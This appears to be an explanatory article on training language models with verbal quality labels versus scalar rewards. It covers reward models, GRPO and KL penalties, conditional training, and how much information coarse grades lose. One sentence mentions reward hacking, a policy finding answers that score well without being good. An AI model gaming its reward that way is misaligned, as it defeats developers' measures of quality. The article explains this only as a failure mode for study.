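# Verbal Quality Labels and Scalar Rewards as Training Signals for Language Models

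## What are verbal labels and scalar rewards, and how does each train a model?

A large language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), drawing one, and repeating. Training on a large body of text makes the model fluent but does not ensure that its answers are correct or safe, so developers add further rounds of training that use a *judge's* assessments of the model's own answers to change the model. The judge may be a paid annotator, an ordinary user or a second language model. Its assessment can be a *scalar reward* (a single number for an answer), a *verbal label* (a word or phrase from a small fixed set, such as "excellent" or "harmful") or a *critique* (free-form written feedback).

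Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a system by trial and reward, and its algorithms need the reward to be a number. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, point out that this requirement dates from a time when the systems being trained could not read. Because a language model can read, it can also be trained on judgments left in words, by learning which answers go with which words.

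Suppose a user asks for a Python function that flattens a nested list, and the model returns code that a judge considers "correct, but slow". How this judgment changes the model depends on whether it is used as a verbal label or converted to a scalar reward.

### The judgment as a number

In the standard procedure, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it, the judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one instead of giving each a number. Each choice gives a *preference pair*, with one chosen and one rejected answer. A *reward model* learns from many such pairs to output a scalar reward for any single answer. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into one number.

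The step from choices to numbers rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden strength r, and that the judge's choices reflect those strengths with some noise:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the judge's choices as probable as possible, by lowering the loss −log P(chosen beats rejected) on each pair. The loss is about 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scores it 2 lower, which leads to a larger correction.

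The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward has no effect. A reward of 0.8 therefore has meaning only relative to the rewards of other answers. The recipe also tends to discard how strongly annotators preferred one answer to another. Lambert reports that when annotators rate answers from 1 to 5, the most common practice is to keep only which answer scored higher, so 5 against 2 counts the same as 5 against 4. For Llama 2, Meta's developers included the strength of the preference in the loss, as a margin the reward difference had to exceed, but they removed it for Llama 3 when the benefit shrank.

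Say the reward model gives the slow function 0.8. That number now has to move the weights of the *policy*, which is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Policy-gradient algorithms, the family that made this kind of training popular, do it by multiplication:

change in weights ∝ (how good the answer was) × (direction that makes the answer more probable)

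The answer becomes more likely if the first factor is positive and less likely if it is negative. Using the raw reward of 0.8 as that factor would be noisy. If all rewards were positive, training would raise the probability of every sampled answer, and the useful signal would lie in small differences between the increases. The algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from the reward to get the *advantage*, which measures how much better an answer did than the policy's average. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard, estimates the baseline with an additional model, usually about as large as the policy.

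*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the advantage of answer i is:

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If the slow function scored 0.8 and three other answers to the same prompt scored 0.4, 0.4 and 0, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.28. The slow function's advantage is then about +1.4, so training makes it more probable. If the other three had all scored 0.9, training would have made the slow function less probable, even with the same score of 0.8. GRPO in this form also applies one advantage to every token of the answer, so the lines that make the code correct and the line that makes it slow become more or less probable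 together.

Dividing by the standard deviation favours prompts whose answers vary little in reward, which Lambert describes as a bias. Take eight answers to a maths problem, with reward 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right answer gets an advantage of 1 if four are right, but about 2.6 if it is the only one. Lambert notes a proposal to drop the division, though this would weaken the training signal from hard problems that the policy rarely solves.

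The same division removes the scale of the rewards, so when a developer converts verbal grades to numbers, only the order and relative spacing of those numbers affect training. With two grades, any pair of numbers gives identical training as long as "good" gets the higher one, so "bad" and "good" can be 0 and 1, or −5 and 100. With three grades, the spacing matters too, and the developer chooses it, because the judge's words only give an order. Suppose a group contains one "poor", one "fair" and one "excellent" answer. If the grades are coded as 0, 1 and 2, the fair answer has an advantage of zero and training pushes it neither up nor down. If they are coded as 0, 1 and 10, it has an advantage of about −0.6 and training pushes it down.

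One more piece completes this route. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the judge, and a policy that climbs its score for long enough can find answers that score well without being good, the failure that researchers call *reward hacking*. The usual brake is a *KL penalty*, a cost on the policy for moving away from the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before this round of training. Lambert puts the whole objective in one line:

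maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here it is the average, over answers the policy now writes, of the natural logarithm of the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. An answer that has become ten times more likely contributes 2.3 to that average, and β sets the penalty's weight. PPO-style training commonly subtracts the penalty from the reward token by token. *DeepSeekMath* keeps it as a separate term in the loss, with β at 0.04, so that it does not complicate the advantage calculation. According to Lambert, many developers who train models on reasoning problems with checkable answers now omit the penalty. Two experiments that both report a "scalar reward baseline" can therefore differ considerably in how freely the policy could move away from the reference model.

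### The judgment as words

Luo and colleagues instead train the policy on the verbal feedback itself. The reference model writes the slow function, and the judge writes "correct, but slow". The developer places that feedback between two special markers in front of the prompt, and the policy learns to predict the answer, token by token, given the feedback and the prompt. After training, the user puts the feedback a good answer would earn between the same markers, for instance that the code is correct, efficient and compact, and the policy writes an answer to match. This method is called *conditional training*, and the feedback supplied at generation time is the *target label*, which can be one word or a paragraph.

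Conditional training makes the slow function more probable given the words "correct, but slow", and a crashing answer more probable given a complaint about crashing. It has no step that lowers an answer's probability. *DeepSeekMath* writes the update of every common training method as the direction that makes an answer more probable, times a coefficient. In GRPO, the coefficient reflects the judgment of the answer. In supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, the coefficient is always 1. Conditional training uses the supervised update, so its coefficient is also 1, and the judgment is in the input instead.

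It is less obvious why this should produce answers better than those in the data. Fully satisfactory answers may be rare among the reference model's samples, so the policy may have trained on few examples with wholly positive feedback. Luo and colleagues rely on what the model already learned about language. After training on some answers labelled "correct, but slow" and others labelled "fast, but wrong", it may be able to write one that is both correct and fast, much as an image generator can draw a banana surfing on the ocean without having trained on such a picture. They also prove that the ideal policy under positive feedback solves a KL-penalised reward problem of its own, which gives the approach some theoretical support. The approach still depends on the model understanding the feedback well, which a numeric reward does not require.

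In a second stage, the policy trains on its own output. The policy writes answers with praise in the slot, the judge writes new feedback on them, and training continues with that feedback replacing the praise. If the policy was asked for efficient code but wrote another slow function, the training data labels that function as slow.

### Three choices that are easy to confuse

Training with verbal labels and training with scalar rewards can differ in the form of the judge's answer, the form in which the policy receives the judgment, and the rule for updating the policy. Developers make these three choices separately, and existing methods combine them freely.

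A verbal judgment can be converted into a scalar reward. A widely used prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench instructs a language-model judge to compare two answers, write a short explanation, and finish with a letter for the winner or for a tie. Developers who use such judges to make training data keep the letter, form a preference pair, and can fit a Bradley-Terry reward model to the pairs, which then gives the policy a numerical reward. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), places this conversion at the most compressed end of a spectrum that begins with critiques kept whole. The survey counts the entire spectrum as verbal, including training on plain pairwise rankings, so readers can't tell from the word "verbal" alone what signal the policy received.

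Scalar rewards can also be converted into verbal labels. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) takes a reward model's toxicity scores, divides them into five quantiles, and labels these "very toxic", "toxic", "medium toxic", "slightly toxic" and "nontoxic". The policy then trains on the labels. Each label holds less information than the score it replaces, so if a policy trained this way does better than one trained on the raw scores, a richer judgment cannot be the reason.

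| Method | What the judge gives | What reaches the policy | How the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference pairs, in Lambert | a choice between two answers | a number that multiplies the update | policy gradient, often with a KL penalty |
| Language-model judge, in Lambert | an explanation and a winner | a number that multiplies the update | policy gradient, often with a KL penalty |
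| Named quantiles, in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* | a number | a phrase in the prompt | prediction of the answer |
| Critiques in the prompt, in Luo and colleagues | a critique | the critique in the prompt | prediction of the answer |
| Rejection sampling, in *DeepSeekMath* | right or wrong | no judgment, only the right answers | prediction of the answer |

As the last row shows, a judgment can shape a model that never sees it in any form. In rejection sampling, the developer discards the wrong answers and trains on the rest. In other cases, a label and a number are just two ways of recording the same judgment. For example, reward models that grade each step of a solution often learn from the labels "correct", "neutral" and "incorrect", which the training code stores as 1, 0 and −1.

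The first and fourth rows differ in all three choices, so if one outperformed the other, the result wouldn't show which choice was responsible. A cleaner test of words against numbers would keep the judge and the update rule the same and vary only the text in the slot, with "score: 0.8" in one run and "good" in the other. The source of the answers would also need to stay the same, because *DeepSeekMath* found that training on answers from the current policy beat training on answers from the frozen starting model, even with the same update rule.

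### Can one number hold a goal?

The idea behind training on scalar rewards is the *reward hypothesis*, proposed in 2004 by Richard Sutton, a co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can, without distortion, be "thought of as maximization of the expected value" of the running total of a single scalar signal, the reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Sutton and colleagues, 2021) makes a different claim, that the abilities we associate with intelligence arise in the service of maximising reward. It also argues that a scalar can represent a goal with several parts, as a weighted combination of objectives.

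Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a weighted sum can never select some good solutions. Suppose one answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a second scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.4 on both. Any weights that add up to 1 give the third answer 0.4, while the better of the other two always gets at least 0.5. No choice of weights selects the balanced answer, though many people would choose it. This is a decisive objection to weighted sums but a weaker one to scalar rewards, because the lower of the two scores is also a single number, and using it as the reward does select the balanced answer. A reward model that learns from overall preferences doesn't need weights either, since it can fit whatever trade-off the judges made.

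Their second example is harder to work around. Someone may want safety first, with helpfulness only to break ties. Vamplew and colleagues note that no scalar can represent such an ordering. For single answers graded from 1 to 5 on each count, 10 × safety + helpfulness does give exactly the right order. But training maximises *average* reward, so gains in helpfulness on some answers can offset a loss of safety on another. Under that formula, a policy that drops one grade of safety in one answer out of a hundred lowers its average reward by 0.1, but raises it by 0.99 if doing so gains it a grade of helpfulness in each of the other ninety-nine.

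*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) treats a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over possible histories, and proves that a reward can express the goal if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility. One of these, continuity, requires that for any three outcomes in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Safety-first preferences violate continuity, because no chance of the unsafe outcome is small enough to accept. The fifth axiom concerns timing and is needed only when the reward depends on the latest step alone. A reward model takes the whole prompt and answer as input, so the four classical axioms are enough for training on single answers.

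Skalse and Abate argue in *The Reward Hypothesis is False* that a scalar reward that depends only on the latest step cannot express multi-objective or risk-averse goals. Bowling and colleagues agree that a reward can fail to express such goals, and trace each failure to an axiom or assumption that the goal violates. The remaining dispute is whether a goal that violates an axiom is a proper goal. A safety rule with a literal "never" violates the continuity axiom, but it seems odd to call the developer who wrote it confused.

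Putting the judgment into words does not by itself solve these problems. "Poor", "fair" and "good" lie on one scale, just as 0, 1 and 2 do. The label "helpful but unsafe" keeps two goals separate, but a pair of numbers would too. Verbal labels can address a third complaint from Vamplew and colleagues, that an agent with only a blended reward to learn from has no basis for adapting when priorities change. Conditional training lets the user change the target label after training, provided the training labels named the goals separately.

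## How can a word in the prompt do the work of a reward?

Even a mediocre answer is a good example of how to answer in a mediocre way. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) uses this observation to train reinforcement learning agents. If the policy is given the grade before it predicts the answer, every answer in the data is a correct example of its grade. Training can then be plain imitation, and the preference for good answers is introduced only when someone chooses which grade to put in the prompt.

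### The loop, round by round

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* describes conditional training as a short loop. One of its tasks is summarising Reddit posts, with the labels "Excellent", "Good", "Mediocre", "Bad" and "Horrible".

1. The policy writes answers. In the first round it sees only the post, and it writes 96 summaries of each one.
2. The judge labels the answers. Here the judge is a reward model, so the training code sorts the 96 summaries by score and gives each fifth its own label.
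3. The policy trains on the labelled answers by lowering −log P(summary | label, post). To save time, the code uses only ten summaries per post, two for each label.
4. The next round repeats these steps with "Excellent" as the target label in front of every post, where it also stays in use.

The label in this loop describes the same answer that the policy learns to predict. Tayal and colleagues describe the wider family of methods as training on a prompt, a critique of a first answer and a revised answer, but this loop has no revised answer. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A policy like the one described above uses feedback as a goal to meet, while the method in that paper uses it as a state, or information about an attempt that helps determine whether the attempt succeeded.

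### Where the idea came from

In language models, the idea goes back to *control codes*, short markers placed before a text to indicate what kind of text follows. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters with such codes, most of them based on the source of each text. Product reviews also carried their star ratings. After the code for a review and "Rating: 5.0", the model praised a hair product, and after "Rating: 1.0" it called a phone case a complete waste of money. The ratings came with the data, and the aim was to control what the model wrote rather than to improve it by some judge's standard.

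In 2019, reinforcement learning researchers tried putting the reward in the input. In *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) trained agents to follow commands of the form "obtain so much total reward in so much time". Kumar and colleagues worked on nearly the same algorithm at the same time. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) used the architecture behind language models to predict an agent's next action from its past and the total reward it should reach.

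*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) combined the two lines of work. Its algorithm samples text from a language model, sorts the samples into quantiles by reward, and trains the model on each sample with a token for its quantile in front. It then samples new text with the best quantile's token in the prompt and repeats the process. The tokens were new symbols, so the model had to learn their meaning from scratch. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* kept the loop but replaced the symbols with ordinary words.

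*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) describes a variant that puts two answers in one training text: the question, the word "Bad" with a weak answer, then the word "Good" with a stronger one. The model learns to predict the good answer after the bad one. Because the two are often similar, it could just copy, so training hides up to 5% of the earlier tokens at random. In use, the prompt includes only the "Good" label. Human raters preferred the resulting summaries to those from plain conditional training by 42% to 30%, averaged over three criteria, and the rest were ties.

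### What the ideal policy looks like

An example with three answers shows how far a label moves the policy. Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. The judge is not fully consistent, and calls A "excellent" in 10% of cases, B in 40% and C in 50%.

Out of 1,000 samples, about 500 are A, and 50 of those are labeled "excellent". So are 120 of the 300 samples of B and 100 of the 200 samples of C. The policy then trains on these 270 answers with "excellent" in the prompt. Its loss is lowest when it reproduces their proportions, so it writes A with probability 50/270, or 0.19, B with 0.44 and C with 0.37.

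Luo and colleagues state this in general form. Write x for the prompt, o for an answer, c for the label or critique, and π_ref(o|x) for the reference model's probability of the answer. The best possible policy after training is then:

ideal policy(o | x, c) = π_ref(o|x) · p(c|x,o) / Z

Here p(c|x,o) is the chance that the judge gives feedback c to answer o, and Z is the overall chance of that feedback, 0.27 in the example. The formula is Bayes's rule, with the reference model as the prior, the label as the evidence, and the ideal policy as the posterior. How common each label is in the training data does not matter, as long as it occurs at all, because the policy learns a separate distribution of answers for each label. The summarisation code above can therefore keep two summaries for every label without distorting which summaries the policy learns to write for "Excellent".

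So far no reward has appeared. It enters through a result about the KL-penalised objective that Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, set out for language models. For any reward r, the policy that maximises average reward minus β times the KL distance from the reference model is:

π*(o|x) = π_ref(o|x) · exp(r(x,o)/β) / Z

The constant Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats for agents that act over many steps, rewrites the objective in terms of this π*:

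average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β × KL(policy ‖ π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when the policy equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

Suppose the reward is log p(c|x,o), the logarithm of the probability that the answer earns the target label, and β is 1. Since exp(log p) = p, the optimum becomes π_ref(o|x) · p(c|x,o) / Z, which is the ideal policy of conditional training. In the example, A has a reward of −2.30, B has −0.92 and C has −0.69. The highest possible reward is 0, for an answer that always earns the label. If an answer never earns it, the reward is minus infinity and the ideal policy gives that answer zero probability, however likely it was under the reference model.

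Conversely, any reward with an upper limit can be converted into the chance that an answer earns a label, using the formula exp((r − maximum r)/β). If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.5, an answer with reward 0.8 has a 67% chance of earning the label, and an answer with reward 0 has a 14% chance. In theory, then, a word in the prompt and a penalised reward can specify the same target.

Reinforcement learning on this reward would require the value of log p(c|x,o), the log probability that comment c follows answer o to prompt x. Nobody can compute this when the feedback comes from a human judge or is a free-text critique. As Luo and colleagues point out, a developer can only collect samples of feedback. Imitation needs only those samples to reach the same result.

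Switching to imitation changes which errors tend to remain when the trained policy cannot match the ideal policy exactly. Imitation measures the mismatch over answers the ideal policy would write, so the loss is large when the trained policy misses some of them, and the trained policy tends to keep some bad answers. Reinforcement learning measures the mismatch over answers the trained policy writes, so the penalty is largest for writing answers the ideal policy avoids, and the trained policy tends to drop some good ones.

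The logarithm also matters when comparing labels with numbers. The obvious scalar baseline gives a reward of 1 for "excellent" and 0 for anything else, so an answer's average reward is p instead of log p. With β at 1, the optimum for the three answers is then 0.42, 0.34 and 0.25, much closer to the reference model than the 0.19, 0.44 and 0.37 that conditioning gives. Since the judge, the answers and β are the same in both cases, a gap between two such runs could come entirely from the shape of the reward, and would not show that using words made a difference.

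### What repeated rounds do

In the second round, the policy writes with "excellent" already in the prompt, so the new data contain few copies of A. The judge's habits have not changed. Training finds the ideal policy by the same rule as before, with the first-round policy in the place of the reference model, and so multiplies by p(c|x,o) once more. It follows from the update in Luo and colleagues that if every round uses the same target label, trains only on fresh answers and fits them perfectly, then:

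policy after k rounds ∝ π_ref(o|x) · p(c|x,o)^k

Because p^k equals exp(k · log p), running k rounds gives the optimum of the same penalised objective with the KL penalty weight β reduced from 1 to 1/k.

| Rounds | Equivalent β | A | B | C | Chance of "excellent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference model) | | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
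| 10 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.49 |

After one round the policy still prefers B to C, although C is more likely to earn the label, because the reference model gave B a higher probability. C overtakes B in the second round, and with enough rounds the policy produces only C. Korbak and colleagues describe the same result for reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, where the optimal policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward. They stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

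Conditional training is therefore the same kind of optimiser as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, though gentler at first. The developer sets the pressure through the number of rounds instead of through β. As a rough comparison, the β of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* would correspond to 25 rounds if the reward there were log p, though that reward is on another scale. The nominal β is also an unreliable guide to a real run. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often change little in practice, compared with stopping once the policy has moved a set distance from the reference model.

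The pressure from repetition also appears in real training. When some of the target feedback in Luo and colleagues' experiments praised concision, the policy's answers became shorter over successive rounds, and the loss became unstable.

Actual systems depart from the formula in several ways. Quark keeps answers from earlier rounds in its data, which weakens the effect. If half of the second round's data came from the reference model and half from the first-round policy, the three answers would end at 0.11, 0.46 and 0.44 instead of 0.05, 0.47 and 0.49. Quark also adds a KL penalty to the imitation loss, on top of the one that conditioning implies. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* dropped this added penalty for summaries because it had little effect, perhaps since one round of conditioning already stays fairly close to the reference model. Luo and colleagues draw the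 target from a collection of positive comments, so each round starts from a mixture of policies with different targets.

How the judge assigns the labels matters more. Suppose a judge checks each final answer against the known solution and is always right. Every correct answer then has p = 1 and every wrong one has p = 0. The first ideal round removes all wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in the same proportions, and later rounds change nothing because they multiply by 1. Luo and colleagues prove that the result also maximises a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong with no KL penalty. If the labels instead mark the best fifth, second fifth and so on, training never stops favouring better answers, because a fifth of the answers always get the lowest label and the standard for "Excellent" rises as the policy improves.

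### Where the ideal stops applying

The formula holds only for feedback that the reference model's answers can receive. If no answer in the data was labelled "excellent", the policy's response to that word depends on how it generalises from other labels and from the word's ordinary meaning. A policy might also learn from "correct, but slow" and "fast, but wrong" to write code that is correct and fast, but this requires the same kind of generalisation, and the derivation does not show that it will happen.

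Work on agents suggests caution here. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, explain why standard methods that condition on total reward can do no better than the best single run in their data. In their toy example, three runs earn total rewards of 80, 81 and 75. Combining steps from different runs would earn more than 81, but a policy that aims for a total found in the data never combines them. They fix this by looking up the best reachable total again at every step, which doesn't directly help when the judge gives one label to a finished answer. A language model can use the meaning of the words in a label, whereas the agents had only numbers, but experiments are needed to test whether this is enough to overcome the limit.

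A label can also be present but rare. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the same reweighting formula for agents and limit how much reward an imperfectly trained policy can lose compared with the ideal one. Applied to single answers with rewards between 0 and 1, their bound is:

lost reward ≤ √(2L) / α

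L is the average error that remains after training, measured as a KL distance, and α is the chance that an answer in the data has the target label. At the same L, the guarantee is 27 times weaker for a label that 1% of answers have than for one that 27% have, as in the example. The part of their bound that depends on the amount of data is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving that part takes sixteen times as many examples. These are worst-case figures, and a trained model may do much better.

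The same paper gives a case in which one round improves the policy too little. Suppose the reference model writes a good answer 1% of the time and a bad one 99% of the time, and the judge labels each correctly with probability 0.99. Half of the answers labelled good are then actually bad, so the policy conditioned on the good label still writes the bad answer half of the time. Brandfonbrener and colleagues study training on a fixed dataset, where no choice of target can fix this. A second round on fresh answers from the new policy would raise the share of good answers to 99%.

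Another of their examples concerns luck. One action always earns 0.9, while a second earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. A policy conditioned on a reward of exactly 1 always picks the second action, because the first never earns 1, and so the policy averages only 0.1. The equivalent with labels is a choice between an answer that every rater calls "good" and one that a tenth of raters call "excellent" and the rest call "poor". Conditioning on "excellent" selects the second answer every time. Conditioning on "good" instead fixes this particular case.

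The example also shows a drawback of conditional training. The developer does not have to choose how far apart to space the grades, but only because, with a single target label, every other grade counts equally as a miss, whether it was "good" or "poor".

Finally, the trained policy has to use the label. Kumar and colleagues found that their agents did substantially better when the target value multiplied the signals inside every layer of the network, which keeps the network from ignoring that value. Language models seem to use the label without a special design. Luo and colleagues' policy solved 68.5% of a set of maths problems when given wholly positive feedback and 17.1% when given wholly negative feedback.

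Even a policy that follows the label closely only approximates the ideal. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained a small model from scratch, with a good marker in front of each sentence whose toxicity score from a classifier fell below a threshold and a bad marker in front of the rest. Text generated under the good marker had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary training. Some of the remaining toxicity may be text that an overly lenient threshold allowed, and some may come from the model not fully learning the difference between the two markers. More training on the same labels could reduce only the second part.

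## How much information is lost when a judgment becomes a label or a number?

In the toxicity experiment by Korbak, Shi and colleagues, a sentence just under the threshold received the same marker as a perfectly clean one. The marker still reflected toxicity, but *rounding* removed the finer differences. Luo and colleagues give an example of information lost by *merging* several qualities into one number. A redundant but correct answer and a compact answer with many typos might both get a reward of 0.8. A finer scale would not help, because rewards of 0.80 and 0.81 still would not show which answer has the typos.

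### How much a noisy judge can convey

Information theory measures rounding losses in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. One of K possible labels carries at most log₂ K bits, which is 1 bit for two labels, 2.3 for five and 6.6 for a hundred. It carries that much only if the judge uses all the labels equally often. A judge who calls 90% of answers "good" and the rest "bad" conveys at most 0.47 bits per label on average.

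Mistakes reduce the figure much further. Suppose half of the answers are good and half are bad, and the judge's label is wrong 25% of the time in both cases. Someone who reads the label still has this much uncertainty about the answer:

−0.25 × log₂ 0.25 − 0.75 × log₂ 0.75 = 0.81 bit

The label reduced the uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.81 bit, so it carried about 0.19 bit of information. A judge who is wrong 10% of the time conveys 0.53 bit.

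Error rates like these are realistic when annotators compare two answers from the same model, because such answers are often close in quality. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) assume that annotators make more mistakes as the quality gap shrinks. In their worked cases, annotators pick the better answer 67.5% of the time (0.09 bit per comparison) when gaps are small relative to the noise in their judgments, and 84.3% of the time (0.37 bit) when gaps are about three times as large. They suggest comparing answers to different prompts, where the gaps are larger on average. However, GRPO uses only differences between answers to the same prompt, so some of the extra information might not help it.

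Noise also limits how fine a scale is worth having. Say that the true quality of answers varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the judge's scores miss the true quality with a standard deviation of 1 point. If both follow a normal distribution, a score with unlimited decimals carries:

½ × log₂(1 + 2²/1²) = 1.16 bits

Rounding to whole points lowers this to about 1.12 bits. Rounding to steps of two points, which leaves about five labels on a ten-point scale, lowers it to about 1.0, and splitting scores into "good" and "bad" at the average lowers it to 0.54. Five labels therefore carry nearly twice as much information as two, but decimals add almost nothing to whole points, because differences smaller than the judge's noise are mostly noise.

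Converting a score into words cannot recover what is missing. The *data-processing inequality*, a basic theorem of information theory, covers any label that depends on the answer only through the score:

information(answer; label) ≤ information(answer; score)

The names for the toxicity quantiles, for example, add no information about the text. The policy might still learn more from the names, since it has already learned what "toxic" means, and the theorem does not limit how well a learner uses a signal. The theorem also does not apply when a judge rereads the answer before choosing the words, or when a second judge gives an opinion, because these are new measurements.

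### What GRPO does with a coarser grade

Suppose a judge gives four answers to the same prompt scores of 9, 8, 8 and 3. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 2.35. The table shows the GRPO advantages computed from these scores and from the same scores converted to pass or fail.

| Reward | Answer scored 9 | First answer scored 8 | Second answer scored 8 | Answer scored 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
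| Full score | +0.85 | +0.43 | +0.43 | −1.71 |
| Pass at 8 or more | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Pass at 9 or more | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

A pass mark of 8 erases the difference between 9 and 8, and a pass mark of 9 erases the difference between 8 and 3. The second loss is much worse. If the judge has the one-point noise described above, and these answers vary in quality as much as those in that example, there is only a 74% chance that the answer scored 9 is really better than one scored 8, but a 99.9% chance that an answer scored 8 is better than the one scored 3. A pass mark of 9 therefore discards the more reliable distinction and keeps the doubtful one. It also makes training push down two decent answers that the full scores would have pushed up.

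*Learning from Failures* (2026) points out that a pass/fail reward gives every failed answer in a group the same negative advantage, whatever its mistake. A proof with one slip near the end is penalized as much as a page of nonsense. If all the answers fail, or all pass, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

GRPO also loses information from full scores, because adding a constant to all of a group's scores or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change the advantages. Scores of 4.5, 4, 4 and 1.5 give the same advantages as 9, 8, 8 and 3, so training reinforces three poor answers as strongly as it would three good ones. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a basic flaw when the scores are meant to reflect correctness. GRPO is most likely to reinforce poor answers early in training or on hard problems, where most answers fail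 and the group's average is low.

To fix this, Garg and colleagues replace the baseline, normally the group's mean, with either the mean or the lowest score that counts as correct, whichever is higher. If that score is 6, the weak group's scores minus the baseline are −1.5, −2, −2 and −4.5, so training pushes all four answers down, the best of them least. The strong group's mean of 7 is already above 6, so its baseline stays the same. In their experiments, models trained on coding tasks with this baseline did better on maths than models trained with GRPO, and models trained on maths with it did better on coding. The method depends on knowing where "correct" begins on the judge's scale, and they leave open how to choose that threshold.

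The spacing of the scores matters less in other uses. A developer who only wants to pick the best of several answers can use any scores that rank the answers correctly. Sun and colleagues argue on this basis that a reward model only needs to get the order right. This is true for selection but not for GRPO, where the spacing can determine whether training makes an answer more or less likely.

### Merging several qualities into one reward

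Developers often score an answer on several criteria and add up the scores. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show what GRPO then loses in the smallest possible case, with two answers and two yes-or-no criteria. Each answer's total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. They are the same if the totals are 0 and 2, although the better answer now wins on both criteria. (These figures use the sample standard deviation. The population version in the examples above would give −1 and +1.)

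GDPO, the proposed alternative to GRPO, normalises the reward for each criterion separately within the group and then adds the results. An answer that wins on one criterion and ties on the other still gets +0.71, but an answer that wins on both gets +1.41. When models were trained on maths problems with one reward for correctness and another for staying within a length limit, GDPO raised accuracy on AIME competition problems by up to 6.3% over GRPO for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and by up to 2.3% for one with 4 billion. Omitting GRPO's division by the standard deviation also gives the two answers different values, but in a test on tool use, a model trained this way failed to learn the required output format.

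*BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves in general that if a developer adds the scores before normalising, GRPO treats different trade-offs with the same total alike. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a combined reward can give a correct answer a negative advantage. Suppose correctness is worth 1 point and style up to 1 more. If two answers are correct and stylish, a third is correct but plain, and a fourth is wrong with passable style, the totals might be 2, 2, 1 and 0.5. The mean is 1.375, so the plain correct answer gets a negative advantage and training makes it less likely.

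Separate normalisation does not solve the problem in Luo and colleagues' example. Suppose the redundant answer earns the point for correctness and the compact one earns the point for concision. Their totals are equal, so GRPO gives both an advantage of zero. GDPO gives each answer +0.71 on one criterion and −0.71 on the other, which also add up to zero when the criteria have equal weights.

A developer can break this tie by deciding which criterion comes first. Liu, Dong and colleagues describe rewards that count an easier criterion only if the answer passes a harder one. If concision counts only for correct answers, the redundant answer scores 1 and the compact one scores 0. They found that this improved performance on the prioritized criterion more than giving it a larger weight did. But the developer has to settle the trade-off in advance, and the policy still does not learn that one answer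 was too long and the other had typos.

Some comments do not even give a clear overall verdict. Luo and colleagues mention users who write "I'm so happy" or "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", and any number assigned to these comments would be somewhat arbitrary.

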